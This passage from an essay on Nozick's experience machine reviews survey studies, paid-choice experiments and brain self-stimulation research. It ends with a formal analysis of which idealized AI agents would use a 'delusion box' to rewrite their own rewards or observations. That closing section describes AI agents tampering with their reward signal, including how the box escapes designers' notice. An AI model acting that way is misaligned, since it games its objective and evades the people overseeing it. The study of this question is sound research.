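Weijers wrote his own reversed case, the Trip to Reality. You are at a conference on the experience machine when you are told that you are in one. A blue pill will take you to reality, and a red pill will return you to the machine with no memory of having left. You take the blue pill and find a world much like the one you knew, only a little duller. Nearly all your friends and family are in machines or don't exist. Your father is there, but he isn't the man you know as Dad. Weijers says that dramatically more people choose the machine in this case than in Nozick's, though he bases this on his experience of presenting the two stories, not on a count. People who choose the red pill may simply want their family back, rather than their familiar surroundings, and the same doubt applies to most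 of the reversed cases that researchers have put to respondents.

### Prison, Monaco and an undescribed reality

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, published a survey in 2010 using cases that reverse Nozick's, in which people are already in the machine and choose whether to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he gave them to undergraduates who had not studied philosophy. In the scenario, a man comes to the door and explains that the student's whole life has been a computer program. In the passage quoted in the McConnell Center's *A response to experience machine* (2022), the student learns that the suppliers connected them by mistake, instead of someone else. They can return to their real life or stay and have the suppliers erase their memory of the conversation.

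De Brigard varied what he told students about that real life, with 24 in each group. When he gave no description, 54% chose to return to reality. When real life meant a maximum security prison in West Virginia, 13% did. When it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, the group split evenly.

The 13% who chose reality were three students, in a version where the alternative to the machine was a prison cell. Writers sometimes quote the figure without mentioning the prison. Buscicchi, for example, writes that the share choosing reality fell to 13% when people imagined being connected already, which suggests that seven people in eight prefer the machine once they are used to it. The 54% is the better figure to compare with answers to Nozick's question, because that version doesn't make reality especially good or bad.

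In a later survey by Weijers, 84% of students refused Nozick's machine, while 54% of De Brigard's students chose reality when asked to imagine they were already in a machine. The 30-point gap suggests that people's starting point affects their answers. But if people only wanted to stay where they were, about 84% of De Brigard's students should have stayed in the machine, and just 46% did. Many people seem to want reality enough to leave a familiar life for it. The comparison is rough because the students and the wording were different, and because Nozick's machine promises more pleasure than reality, while De Brigard's undescribed reality might be just as pleasant as the life in the program.

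The Monaco result surprised people more than the prison result did, since no more students left the machine for a fortune in reality than for a reality they knew nothing about. De Brigard concluded that they valued their status quo even if it was virtual. He told another group nothing about reality except that life there was "not at all like" the life they had experienced so far, and 59% of them stayed in the machine. This fits his explanation, but the difference between 54% and 50% is a single student in groups of 24. If half of such a group chooses reality, the true share among similar students could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%, so only the prison result clearly differs from the others.

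Rowland explains the results by pleasure-weighted non-hedonism, the view that reality is good for people in itself but that pleasure counts for more. People who hold this view would stay in the machine to avoid prison and would be more willing to leave it for Monaco. That explains the gap between 13% and 50%, but not why people were no more willing to leave for Monaco than for an undescribed reality. Rowland also points out that the reversed cases don't remove status quo bias, because the machine is now the status quo, so any such bias favours staying in it.

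### Choosing for Boris

To remove the status quo altogether, Weijers needed a person with no settled starting point. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven versions of the story each in August 2012. Of the 79 students who received Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84%) refused the machine.

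Weijers also asked the students to explain their choices. He judged that 34% of those who refused showed imaginative resistance, or failure to accept what a thought experiment stipulates. Some people doubt that the machine will work, for instance, and some students answered "I can't because I have responsibilities to others", although Nozick had tried to rule out both concerns. Another 10% called the machine scary or unnatural, which Weijers put down to overactive imagination, or adding things that the story doesn't contain. Buscicchi thinks this is unfair, since the artificiality of the tank was one of Nozick's reasons for refusing it. A further 9% disliked the idea of coming out every two years.

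These answers explain less of the refusal than one might expect. If we exclude the refusals in the first two groups, about 29 of the 66, and keep all the acceptances, 37 refusals and 13 acceptances remain, so 74% still refuse. Also excluding the people who disliked the two-year breaks lowers the figure to about 70%. This calculation favours acceptance, because nobody has checked the acceptances for similar mistakes. It also assumes that people know why they refused, which Weijers doubts. He suggests that the real cause of a judgement may be unconscious and that some of the reasons were probably invented afterwards.

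In the version that Weijers recommends, a stranger called Boris has just found out that he has unknowingly been switched back and forth between reality and an experience machine, spending half his life in each. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones happened in reality. He must now choose one for good, and he won't remember choosing. Either way, his life will be very different from the reader's. Weijers asked what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and society and assuming that the machines always work. Of the 77 students who read this version, 42 (about 55%) chose the machine.

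Weijers changed Nozick's story in three steps, and acceptance rose from 16% to 55%. He first reworded it to remove distractions, then asked about a stranger instead of the reader, and finally gave the stranger a life divided between the machine and reality. In a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributed 16 points of the rise to the rewording, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to neutralising the status quo, though people often attribute the shift to status quo bias.

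Even the last 12 points are doubtful. The notes to the 2014 paper report a gap of that size from an earlier run in 2011, in which 75 of 124 students (60%) chose the machine for the stranger with the divided life and 45 of 93 (48%) chose it for the ordinary stranger. If the divided life made no difference, a gap that large in that direction would still occur by chance about 5% of the time. For the 2012 run, which produced the 55% figure, the corresponding probability appears to be 46%, which implies a gap of only about two points in groups of this size. The wording had changed between the runs, so that users of the machine made autonomous decisions in the 2011 story but only felt as if they did in the 2012 one. Neutralising the status quo therefore seems to have added between 2 and 12 points, and the rest of the shift came from the other two changes.

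Status quo bias could still explain part of the rest, because people are presumably less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own. The divided life neutralises the status quo, but readers also learn from it that reality has gone badly for Boris, which gives anyone who cares about pleasure a further reason to send him back to the machine. Weijers argues that his version is less biased than the others, but that its result is too close to an even split to provide strong evidence for or against mental state theories.

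### Keeping the people you know

Basil Smith offered a different explanation of De Brigard's results in 2011. Students who left De Brigard's machine would lose everyone they had ever known, so they might stay for the sake of those people even if they had no general dislike of change. Smith tested two reversed cases on people of various backgrounds in two countries. In one, the person would have to start a new life in reality, and 71% chose to stay in the machine. In the other, the suppliers would recreate the person's friends and surroundings in reality, so the person would lose nothing by leaving. Weijers objects that the second case has the freebie problem. He accepts that lost relationships may have made status quo bias look larger in De Brigard's survey than it was, but thinks a noticeable effect would remain.

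Whether wanting to keep the same people counts as a bias depends partly on what is valuable. A parent who would not swap their child for an equally delightful one isn't making a mistake, and Smith regards holding on to friends in the same way. But in a reversed case the friends are part of the program. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, asks whether relationships have to continue in reality or only in our experience. If experience is enough, the machine can supply relationships, and people who stay for their simulated friends are not choosing reality in any sense that helps Nozick.

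Weijers tried to separate these possibilities in the survey he presented in 2018. He asked 140 Americans, recruited online, to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine that serves one person only. Life inside would be vastly more enjoyable and free of health problems, and they would meet enhanced versions of their favourite people, though none of these would be real. Respondents had to say what would be best for themselves, ignoring the effects on others, and 42% said they should accept. Weijers then gave 101 people the same story but added that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, so the respondents would never have contact with them again. In this version, 68% said they should accept.

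The increase of 26 points suggests that many people who chose reality in the first version did so because of the people in it. Weijers concludes that reality loses about half its value without existing relationships. This is hard to explain if contact with reality is good whatever it contains, since a world full of strangers is no less real. It is easier to explain if people value real relationships with particular people, because the second version offers no way of keeping them and a simulation may be the next best option. Attachment to particular people can't explain why the remaining 32% would stay in a world that everyone they loved had left, although Weijers notes that some of them might be attached to familiar places or hope to make new friends.

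Weijers calls the first version basically a clean version of Nozick's, yet 42% accepted it, far more than the 16% he found among students in 2012. The machine was more attractive this time because it also got rid of illness and disability. The respondents were a different group, and they were asked what was best for them, which is not quite the same as whether they would plug in. Any of these differences could have raised the figure, so the two numbers don't show that attitudes changed between 2012 and 2018.

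The survey also collected information about personality, health, well-being and familiarity with technology. People who were more interested in virtual reality, more closed-minded or recently depressed were more likely to accept the first offer. Each extra point of interest in virtual reality, on a seven-point scale, multiplied the odds of staying out by 0.63. In a group that split 58 to 42 in favour of staying out, one more point would change the split to about 47 to 53. But Weijers tested many variables without correcting for their number, and himself described this as fishing. Neither interest in virtual reality nor depression predicted answers to the second version. There, people with supportive relationships were more likely to plug in, which makes sense, as they had the most to lose by staying in a world without their friends.

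In his 2019 talk, Weijers added two cases, this time without a survey. In one, you must enter a machine and can have copies of either the people or the places you like. In the other, everyone else is gone, and you can stay in familiar real surroundings or enter a machine with simulated versions of the people you knew. He expects you to choose the people in both cases, and I suspect most readers would.

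### A pill, and pleasure without anything else

Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, replaced the machine with a less strange alternative, a pill that gives pleasant experiences. Buscicchi reports that 53% of their respondents accepted the pill, while 29% accepted a short version of Nozick's offer. On one reading, people refuse the machine more because they object to tanks and electrodes than because they object to artificial happiness.

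Buscicchi thinks the comparison is misleading. The pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive, so someone who takes it still sees the real world and deals with real people. If respondents value contact with reality, they should be more willing to take the pill than to enter the machine, and they were. Nozick would therefore have predicted the rise of 24 points, though the familiarity of pills could also have produced it. Loss of contact with the world can't have been the main reason that 47% turned down the pill. Buscicchi suggests that the choice is between pleasure and having feelings that suit the situation, which people may also care about.

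Kelly Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, makes the opposite complaint, that Nozick's machine offers too much. She argues that accepting it doesn't make anyone a hedonist, because a person inside could still pursue truth, beauty or philosophy. She proposes a machine that supplies only pleasure, and her survey found that people widely rejected it. This is stronger evidence against hedonism than a refusal of Nozick's machine, since hedonists can't reply that respondents would miss out on pleasure by entering. But it is weaker evidence that people value reality, because someone might refuse pure pleasure out of a desire for a rich and varied inner life, which a more elaborate machine could provide.

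### When both lives are equally pleasant

Most of these surveys mix two questions: whether people value reality at all, and how much pleasure they would give up for it. Rowland separated them by rewriting the Boris story so that the two lives contained equal pleasure. Boris has had half of his most enjoyable experiences in the machine and half in reality, and he knows that he will be equally happy in either. Rowland also ruled out some of the usual ways to avoid the question: the machine won't break, Boris will live equally long either way, and he will not go on living if he chooses neither option. Of 81 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 73 (90%) said that Boris should choose reality. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting either that they had ticked the wrong box or that they thought the machine would be safer or more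 pleasant.

The study gave respondents no option to say that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should believe. Buscicchi thinks this omission severely undermines the study. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 people who chose reality wrote that it made no difference, and most wrote that reality matters in itself. He adds that indifferent people should have split about evenly between the two options, instead of nearly all choosing reality.

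The last point is weak, because even a fairly confident hedonist has a reason to choose reality when they can do so without losing any enjoyment. The written explanations are better evidence, and they make it hard to believe that most of the 73 were indifferent. Still, people who have just had to choose between two answers will look for a reason that fits their choice, and some might have thought differently if they had been given a third option. The 90% is probably too high, but we don't know by how much. In Weijers's original Boris story, where reality meant a much less enjoyable life, 45% chose it.

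### Whether philosophers answer better

Philosophers refuse the machine about as often as students do. For the 1,642 philosophers asked in the 2020 PhilPapers survey whether they would enter, PhilPeople's *Survey Results* give 13% accepting or leaning towards yes, 77% for no and 10% for other answers. This 13% is unrelated to De Brigard's, which was the share who preferred prison in reality to life in the machine.

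Some philosophers accept that laypeople misread thought experiments but say this doesn't matter, because trained philosophers know which details to ignore. Guido Löhr tested this "expertise defence" in 2018 by giving several versions of the experience machine to philosophers and laypeople. According to Buscicchi, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality showed imaginative resistance or overactive imagination, compared with 39% of the laypeople. One philosopher wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son", and another wrote that his girlfriend would be sad. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople from one version to the next.

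These results are bad for the expertise defence, at least for the experience machine. Buscicchi adds that philosophers may be biased, since textbooks have taught them for decades that one should refuse. But inconsistency may be the wrong thing to measure. If Stevenson is right that people are weighing pleasure against reality, someone who refuses the machine but recommends it to Boris could be weighing them the same way both times, because Boris has had a bad time in reality. Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* defends the usual method of ethics against similar studies of philosophers, and argues that expertise with thought experiments depends on how one considers the scenarios. If so, a quick answer to a questionnaire might not reveal that expertise. That would save the idea of expertise, but the 77% in the PhilPapers survey would then be weak evidence of what experts would conclude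 after careful thought.

The table lists the main results, from the lowest acceptance of the machine to the highest.

| Survey | Respondents | Choice | Machine | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowland | 81 people online | For Boris, with equal pleasure | 10% | 90% |
| PhilPeople | 1,642 philosophers | Would you enter? | 13% | 77% |
| Weijers (2012 run) | 79 students | Nozick's 1974 version | 16% | 84% |
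| Hindriks and Douven | Survey participants | Short version of Nozick's offer | 29% | 71% |
| Weijers (2018) | 140 Americans online | Machine for one person | 42% | 58% |
| De Brigard (2010) | 24 students | Already inside, reality undescribed | 46% | 54% |
| De Brigard (2010) | 24 students | Already inside, reality is Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Survey participants | Experience pill | 53% (pill) | 47% (no pill) |
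| Weijers (2012 run) | 77 students | For Boris, with a divided life | 55% | 45% |
| Weijers (2018) | 101 Americans online | Machine for one person, after family and friends have entered theirs | 68% | 32% |
| De Brigard (2010) | 24 students | Already inside, reality is prison | 87% | 13% |

### Answers to an imaginary offer

Smith also doubted that any survey could test the experience machine, because people filling out a form can't put themselves in the state of mind of someone who really faces the decision. *We can test the experience machine* (2012) answered him in the journal *Ethical Perspectives*, and Smith replied the same year. Buscicchi thinks this detachment is an advantage, since people who are not frightened or excited should judge more rationally which life is better. Both could be right, since calm answers may be a better guide to what people think is good for them but a poor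 guide to what they would do if they were really offered the machine.

The forced choice is another problem. Stevenson objects that the experiments by Kolber, De Brigard and Weijers gave people only two options, with no way to say that they didn't know or found the decision hard. One of his reviewers pointed out that respondents could have written in a third answer, or explained their indecision where Weijers asked for reasons. But few people add their own answers to a questionnaire, and a 55 to 45 split means something different if respondents are nearly indifferent than if both sides are convinced.

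In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) again attributes people's reluctance to psychological factors, including status quo bias and risk aversion, and adds that users of virtual environments such as Second Life find meaning in simulated experiences. But Second Life users share it with many other real people, know where they are, and can log out, so it has little in common with a lifetime alone in a tank. His title is also stronger than his survey supports. Half of his students said they would leave the only life they knew for Monaco, and slightly more said they would leave it for a reality they knew nothing about.

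The surveys support a modest form of Nozick's 1974 claim, that something besides experience matters to many people. The best evidence comes from versions in which choosing reality means giving up a great deal of pleasure and status quo bias has little influence. The 45% who chose reality for Boris are therefore more informative than Rowland's 90%. But Boris is fictional, so those respondents gave up no pleasure of their own, and the choices in all of these surveys were hypothetical.

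## Behaviour with real stakes: paid choices and brain self-stimulation

Nozick's machine doesn't exist, so researchers who want to observe real choices have used smaller substitutes. Two economists asked people to give up some of a stranger's money for the sake of a fact the stranger would never discover. Neuroscientists gave rats, and later a few patients, control over electrodes in their own brains. The economists' results fit the surveys fairly well, but the self-stimulation results seem to contradict them, since some rats kept pressing a lever for current when they should have been eating.

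### Paying for a fact that nobody will notice

Gonzalo Arrieta and Lukas Bolte (2023) registered their experiment under the title *Red or Blue Pill?* Its participants make decisions for another participant, whom the instructions call Alex. Alex will receive two books, the economists Paul Milgrom's *Discovering Prices* and Alvin Roth's *Who Gets What and Why?* Either both books contain notes that the economists wrote to Alex by hand, or both contain fake notes. Once Alex has the books, neither he nor anyone else can tell which pair he received. The participants know that he prefers the genuine notes.

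Alex also gets a bonus, and the participants decide how much of it to give up so that he gets the genuine notes. They answer twelve questions, each a choice between the genuine notes and the fakes. In the first, the genuine notes come with an extra $1, and in the second, neither option comes with money. In the other ten, the fakes come with increasing sums, from $1 to $50. Someone who picks the genuine notes over the fakes plus $7, but prefers the fakes plus $10, thinks the genuine notes are worth between $7 and $10 to Alex. The participants answer the questions twice, once for the case where Alex will learn which books he got and once for the case where he never will.

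Economists usually infer what is good for someone from that person's choices. This method fails here, because if Alex picked the books himself, he would know which ones he had. Arrieta and Bolte therefore ask other people to choose for him, and assume that these people choose as they would for themselves. The bonus has to be a surprise, because if Alex knew what bonus to expect, he could deduce from the amount he received which notes he had. Roth, who wrote one of the two books, quotes this reason from the finished paper in a blog post, *Gonzalo Arrieta defends his dissertation* (2024).

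When Alex never finds out, the two pairs of books give him exactly the same experiences. He reads the same words, has the same doubts about them, and could presumably sell either pair for the same price. A mental state theorist should therefore give him the fakes and the cash. The case resembles the philosophers' comparisons between two lives that feel the same from the inside. Its advantage is that in the later questions, choosing the genuine notes leaves Alex with less money, so only the question with no money attached has the freebie problem.

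By 2024 the paper had a new title, *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*. Its abstract, in Stanford University's conference programme *Session 14* (2024), sorts most participants into three groups. The dollar amounts in the table are invented examples of how each group might answer.

| How participants see Alex's welfare | Share | Example: value of genuine notes if Alex will know | Example: value if he never will |
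|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of his beliefs | 42% | $10 | $10 |
| Dependent on beliefs and reality | 29% | $10 | $4 |
| Dependent only on his beliefs | 22% | $10 | $0 |

About 7% of participants fall outside these groups. An undated abstract of the same paper, subtitled "Preferences Over Mental And External States" and listing Arrieta as Arrieta Zefferino, repeats the percentages and adds that participants differ a great deal. The registered plan was to recruit 1,500 people through Prolific, a website that finds research participants. Even with only 500, sampling error would move the 42% by about four points either way, so chance is not the main worry.

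A bigger worry is that the 42% may include people who weren't paying attention. Anyone who overlooks the difference between the two situations will give the same answers in both, and so look like someone who thinks Alex's beliefs are irrelevant. Arrieta and Bolte tested participants' understanding of the instructions, asked them to explain their choices, and planned to have human coders judge from the explanations who had understood. The sums are also too far apart to detect some small differences. A participant who values the genuine notes at $14 if Alex will know and $11 if he won't would switch to the fakes between $10 and $15 both times, and so appear to value the notes equally in both situations.

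The 29% are harder to interpret. Suppose a participant thinks the genuine notes are worth $20 to Alex if he knows he has them, but sees only a 25% chance that a fact he never discovers can benefit him at all. She should be willing to give up $5 of his bonus (0.25 × $20) when he will never know. A second participant, who is certain that undiscovered facts matter but thinks they matter only a quarter as much as known ones, would also give up $5. The same answer could therefore come from an unsure hedonist or from someone who isn't a hedonist at all. Uncertainty can't easily explain the 42%, because someone with serious doubts would have offered less when Alex was never going to find out.

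A participant who gives up the full amount might still not think that Alex is better off with the genuine notes. People often keep promises to the dead without supposing that the dead benefit, and some participants may have wanted only to respect what Alex asked for. Others may dislike fakes. Arrieta and Bolte interpret the sums as a measure of Alex's welfare, which requires participants to have put these other considerations aside. Silverstein found the same problem in the argument against hedonism, since people can care about something without thinking it good for the person concerned, and paying them to choose does not solve it.

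The registration also describes versions in which participants are told whether Alex thinks he will probably get the genuine notes or probably won't. Giving him the genuine notes satisfies his preference either way, but makes his belief correct only if he expected them. Comparing these versions should show whether people care about Alex being right, apart from his getting what he wants. According to the abstract, the average participant values accurate beliefs. This is closer to Nozick's worry about the tank than the main result is, since the trouble with the tank is partly that its users are wrong about nearly everything. Bolte also lists a paper with Arrieta and the economist Douglas Bernheim, *The Welfare Costs of False Beliefs*.

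Arrieta and Bolte also asked their participants whether they would enter Nozick's machine, and asked about two smaller cases. In one, a man pays a $100 tax towards flood relief that he would have supported gladly, but he never hears of the flood. In the other, an art collective mixes an original Andy Warhol drawing worth $20,000 with 999 perfect copies and sells them all for $250 each, and the participants say whether the buyer who unknowingly got the original is better off. Arrieta and Bolte planned to correlate these answers with the choices about Alex's books, but neither abstract gives the correlations. The one for Nozick's question would help to explain why people refuse the machine. People who refuse because they value reality have a special reason to buy Alex genuine notes, which they would lack if they refused only from fear of tanks. A strong correlation would therefore favour Nozick's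 explanation, but a weak one would be less informative, because a single yes-or-no question is a crude measure.

So at least 71% of participants put some value on a fact that Alex would never learn. Only 45% chose reality for the fictional Boris, but Boris had to give up most of his enjoyment, while Alex stands to lose at most $50. The participants themselves lose nothing. The experiment shows through real choices that many people will let someone else go without a little money for the sake of the truth, but this is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lifetime of one's own pleasure.

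### Rats with a lever

James Olds and Peter Milner came across self-stimulation at McGill University in the early 1950s, after Olds noticed that a rat with an electrode in its brain kept returning to the place where it had received the current. They then put rats in a box with a lever that delivered a brief pulse of current with each press. They reported in a 1954 article that one rat with an electrode in the septal area, a region near the front of the brain, pressed the lever more than 7,500 times in twelve hours of testing. When Olds and Milner switched off the current, the rats soon stopped pressing.

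Rats pressed the lever even faster when the electrodes were in certain other places. Olds reported in 1958 that rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control hunger and thirst, could press around 2,000 times an hour for a whole day. They stopped when they were exhausted, slept, and began again. A hungry rat usually slows down as it fills up, but these rats showed little sign of having had enough.

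In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day to eat, during which they could press one lever for food or another for electrical brain stimulation. Rats with hypothalamic electrodes spent so much of the hour stimulating themselves that they starved, while rats with septal electrodes ate enough to live. The popular story of the rat that starves itself for pleasure is thus true for some electrode placements when food is available for only an hour a day. In a 1964 study by Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer, rats with constant access to both food and stimulation stimulated themselves for weeks but also ate, slept and kept up their weight.

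The starving rats never faced a choice between a real life and a pleasant illusion, so they did not accept anything like Nozick's offer. They had a lever for an hour, and at each moment they preferred to press it again. A rat that fully understood it would starve might have pressed anyway, but the experiment cannot show this, because a rat cannot consider the next month before touching the lever.

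### The human cases

People who stimulate their own brains can think about the month ahead, and they can describe how the current feels. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in patients in the 1950s. His best-known patient, whom he called B-19, was a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and depression. Charles Moan and Heath reported in 1972 that B-19 had worn a device that let him stimulate his septal area for three hours at a time. He pressed the button 900 times in one session, 1,200 in another and 1,500 in a third, or about once every seven seconds in the third. He said the current gave him feelings of pleasure and warmth, and he protested when the researchers disconnected him.

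Moan and Heath used the stimulation to try to make a gay man heterosexual. This was terribly unethical, and it also makes the report less reliable. The treatment depended on the current being pleasant, so the researchers wanted it to be, and a vulnerable patient in their care had reasons to tell them what they hoped to hear.

A 1963 article describes another of Heath's patients, who had electrodes in several places and a button for each. He described the septal button as pleasant, but the one he pressed most often stimulated part of the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, and made him irritable. He said it brought him close to a memory he could not quite grasp, and he kept pressing to try to recall it. Counting presses alone would have wrongly suggested that he enjoyed this button most.

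Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a longer case in 1986. Surgeons had implanted an electrode in the thalamus of a 48-year-old woman to relieve chronic pain. She found that some settings also produced erotic sensations, and came to use the device all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the equipment to get a stronger current. During about two years of heavy use, she had attacks of anxiety and long stretches in which she did almost nothing else. At times she begged her family to limit her access, but each time she soon demanded the device back.

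These are a few of the very many people who have since had electrodes implanted for pain, Parkinson's disease and other conditions. Doctors reported their cases because they were unusual. The cases show that electrical stimulation can take over a person's life, but they are almost no help in estimating how often it would.

### Wanting and liking

Olds and Milner's 1954 title used the term "positive reinforcement", which means only that an animal repeats whatever brings the current. Two years later, in a magazine article called *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds made the bolder claim that the current produces pleasure. If he was right, each press would be a choice of pleasure. Hibbard writes more neutrally of current sent to "the reward center in the rat's brain". But a reward does at least two things, and a single word for it doesn't distinguish them.

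Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, distinguishes "wanting" from "liking". Liking is the pleasure a thing gives when it arrives. Wanting, in his sense, is the pull that makes an animal go after a thing or makes a cue hard to ignore. It differs from a considered desire, since a person can feel the pull of a cigarette while sincerely wishing never to smoke again. Wanting and liking normally go together, because animals mostly pursue what they enjoy.

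To separate wanting from liking, Berridge needed a measure of pleasure that did not depend on pursuit, so he used facial reactions to taste. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. In work that began in the late 1980s, Berridge, Terry Robinson and colleagues destroyed almost all the dopamine in rats' brains. Many scientists then thought this chemical messenger produced pleasure. The rats would no longer seek food or even eat what was in front of them, and they would have starved without tube feeding. But they still licked their lips when sugar reached their tongues, so they had apparently stopped wanting food while still liking it.

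The opposite result, wanting without more liking, matters more for self-stimulation. In 1991 Berridge and Valenstein reported on rats that ate eagerly whenever current ran through electrodes in their hypothalamus. If the current worked by making food taste better, the rats should have licked their lips more at sugar. They didn't, and if anything their reactions became slightly more negative. In 2020 Shelley Warlow, Berridge and a colleague reported an experiment that paired stimulation of part of the amygdala with a metal rod that gave a painful shock. Some rats touched the rod again and again, though it is hard to believe they enjoyed it.

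So an animal can work hard for something that gives it no pleasure, and the number of presses doesn't measure how pleasant the current is. Heath's patient with the elusive memory is a human example. Berridge and Morten Kringelbach suggest that B-19 may be another, since the published reports describe his urge to press and his sexual arousal much more clearly than any great pleasure.

This last suggestion is less secure. B-19 said that the current felt good, and Portenoy's patient described erotic sensations. Facial reactions measure the pleasure of tastes, and an electrode might produce some other pleasure that doesn't show on a rat's face. The same pulse could also produce wanting and liking together, in proportions that depend on the electrode's exact position. Because of Berridge's experiments, anyone who cites the rats as evidence that animals choose pleasure over everything else has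 to show separately that the rats enjoyed the stimulation, though the experiments don't prove that they didn't.

### How an electrode differs from the machine

Nozick's tank surrounds its users with a false world, whereas an electrode leaves the senses alone. The rat still sees its real box and lever, and Portenoy's patient knew that she was at home turning a dial. She lost touch with her family by ignoring them, not by being deceived about them. Nobody in these experiments preferred illusion to reality, because the electrode offered no illusion. In this respect, self-stimulation is more like the pleasure pill of the surveys than the experience machine, and it is also close to the human drug use that Ring and Orseau mention.

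The timing of the choice also differs. Nozick's reader decides in advance and at leisure, from a description, without having felt what the machine provides. The rat discovers the current by accident, and each pulse then helps to bring about the next press. Portenoy's patient agreed to an electrode for her pain and found out about its other effects later. Hibbard's reason for avoiding methamphetamine only helps someone who thinks of it before the first dose. Once the current acts directly on wanting, the person deciding whether to continue no longer has the motives that would have led them to refuse.

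Surveys and lever presses would contradict each other if the same people, in the same frame of mind, said one thing and did the other, but mostly they don't. A person could sincerely refuse a lifetime of artificial bliss today and be unable to let go of the button tomorrow. Portenoy's patient came close to showing this. When she asked her family to take the device away, she gave the sort of answer that people give to Nozick, and when she demanded it back, she behaved like the rats. We can't assume that only the first request reflected what she truly wanted, since people also make resolutions out of shame or to please their relatives. But Nozick asked what people would choose on reflection, and for that question her pleas to her family are better evidence than the repeated use of the device that left a sore on her finger.

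Even better evidence would come from someone who has felt strong artificial pleasure, has returned to an ordinary state, and then decides how much of it to have. Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins described something like this in 2012. Their patient had an electrode near the brain's reward circuits to treat severe anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. He became happier as his doctors raised the voltage, but at the highest setting he found the happiness overwhelming and asked them to turn it down. Before going home he asked for a slightly higher setting than they had settled on, but not the highest setting, and they refused because they thought it unwise.

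## Formal analysis: which idealized agents use the delusion box

Ring and Orseau defined exactly what each of four agents pursues, set no limit on how much it can compute, and worked out whether it would use a delusion box. Researchers who study people and rats, by contrast, have to infer their subjects' goals from behaviour. Ring and Orseau's conclusions hold only for agents that fit the definitions, some of which are less natural than their names suggest.

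### How the agents choose

All four agents choose actions in the same way. In Ring and Orseau's notation, h is the history so far, a is an action and o is an observation, by which they mean the whole percept, including any reward. A utility function u assigns a number to each history. A horizon function w sets how much an agent deciding at time t cares about utility at a later step. The probability ρ comes from the programs that still fit the agent's history. Two equations then define the value of a history and the value of taking an action after it:

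v(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

Here |h| is the length of the history. The value of a history is its own utility plus the value of the best next action. The value of an action is the average value of the histories it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Each equation uses the other, so the calculation runs forward through every possible future. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

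Suppose an agent can pull a lever that gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, or spend one step without reward opening a cupboard that it thinks has a 60% chance of containing a lever that gives 1. With two steps left, pulling the first lever twice earns 1. Opening the cupboard earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 on average, because the agent can go back to the first lever if the cupboard is empty, so it leaves the cupboard shut. With three steps left, the first lever earns 1.5 and opening the cupboard earns 1.6 on average, so the agent opens it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists this kind of trade-off, where worse actions now lead to more reward later, among the problems that AIXI solves. A far-sighted agent may likewise investigate a possible delusion box even if it gives up some reward to do so.

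These equations work for many utility functions, including ones that don't involve reward, but not for all. For example, an agent might get more utility the longer it puts off a certain action, but none if it never takes it. Waiting one more step is always better, so the agent has no best plan. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) excludes such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future can change utility only slightly. Ring and Orseau avoid the problem with horizon functions, which give the future less weight or ignore it after some point.

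The four agents differ only in what they count as utility and when they count it.

| Agent | Utility of a history | When it counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | Equally at each step up to a fixed horizon | Uses the box |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | Half as much for each step of delay | Uses the box |
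| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted its input correctly, otherwise 0 | Equally at each step up to a fixed horizon | Uses the box |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the probability that its prior gave to the history | Only at one fixed distance in the future | Avoids constant use |

### What the box changes

With a delusion box, every action is a pair ⟨d, aᵉ⟩ of a program d and an action aᵉ in the inner environment. The inner environment receives aᵉ and produces an observation oᵉ. The box then runs d on oᵉ, and the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). Suppose a cleaning robot's oᵉ consists of a picture of a dirty floor and a reward of 0.2. If d changes nothing, the robot receives both as they are. If d overwrites only the reward, the robot receives the same picture and a reward of 1. The robot could also write a d that replaces the picture with one of a clean floor. Everitt and Hutter use a narrower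 version, in which the delusion function can change only the reward.

The inner environment has no access to the program d. Ring and Orseau adopt this rule for simplicity, but it makes the box safer to use than any real counterpart would be, because nothing in the world can react to the agent's self-delusion. No designer will notice it and unplug the agent. Ring and Orseau's later analysis, in which the environment can alter the agent's code, removes some of this protection.

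### When the reward-seeker switches

A reward-seeking agent could program the box to give it a reward of 1 at every step, which is the maximum. It isn't certain that the box exists, so whether it tries this depends on p, the probability it gives to the box's existence, and on r, the reward it expects per step if it doesn't use the box. Ring and Orseau compare the two options as follows:

- Using the box is worth at least p × 1, since the agent gets full reward if the box exists and can't get less than 0 if it doesn't.
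- Not using the box is worth at most p × r + (1 − p) × 1, which equals 1 − p(1 − r).

The agent will certainly prefer the box once p is greater than 1 − p(1 − r), which simplifies to p > 1/(2 − r). If the agent expects a reward of 0.5 without the box, it will use the box at the latest when p passes two thirds. If it expects 0.9, the bound is about 0.91. An agent that already expects a reward of 1 has nothing to gain from the box, and its bound is 1.

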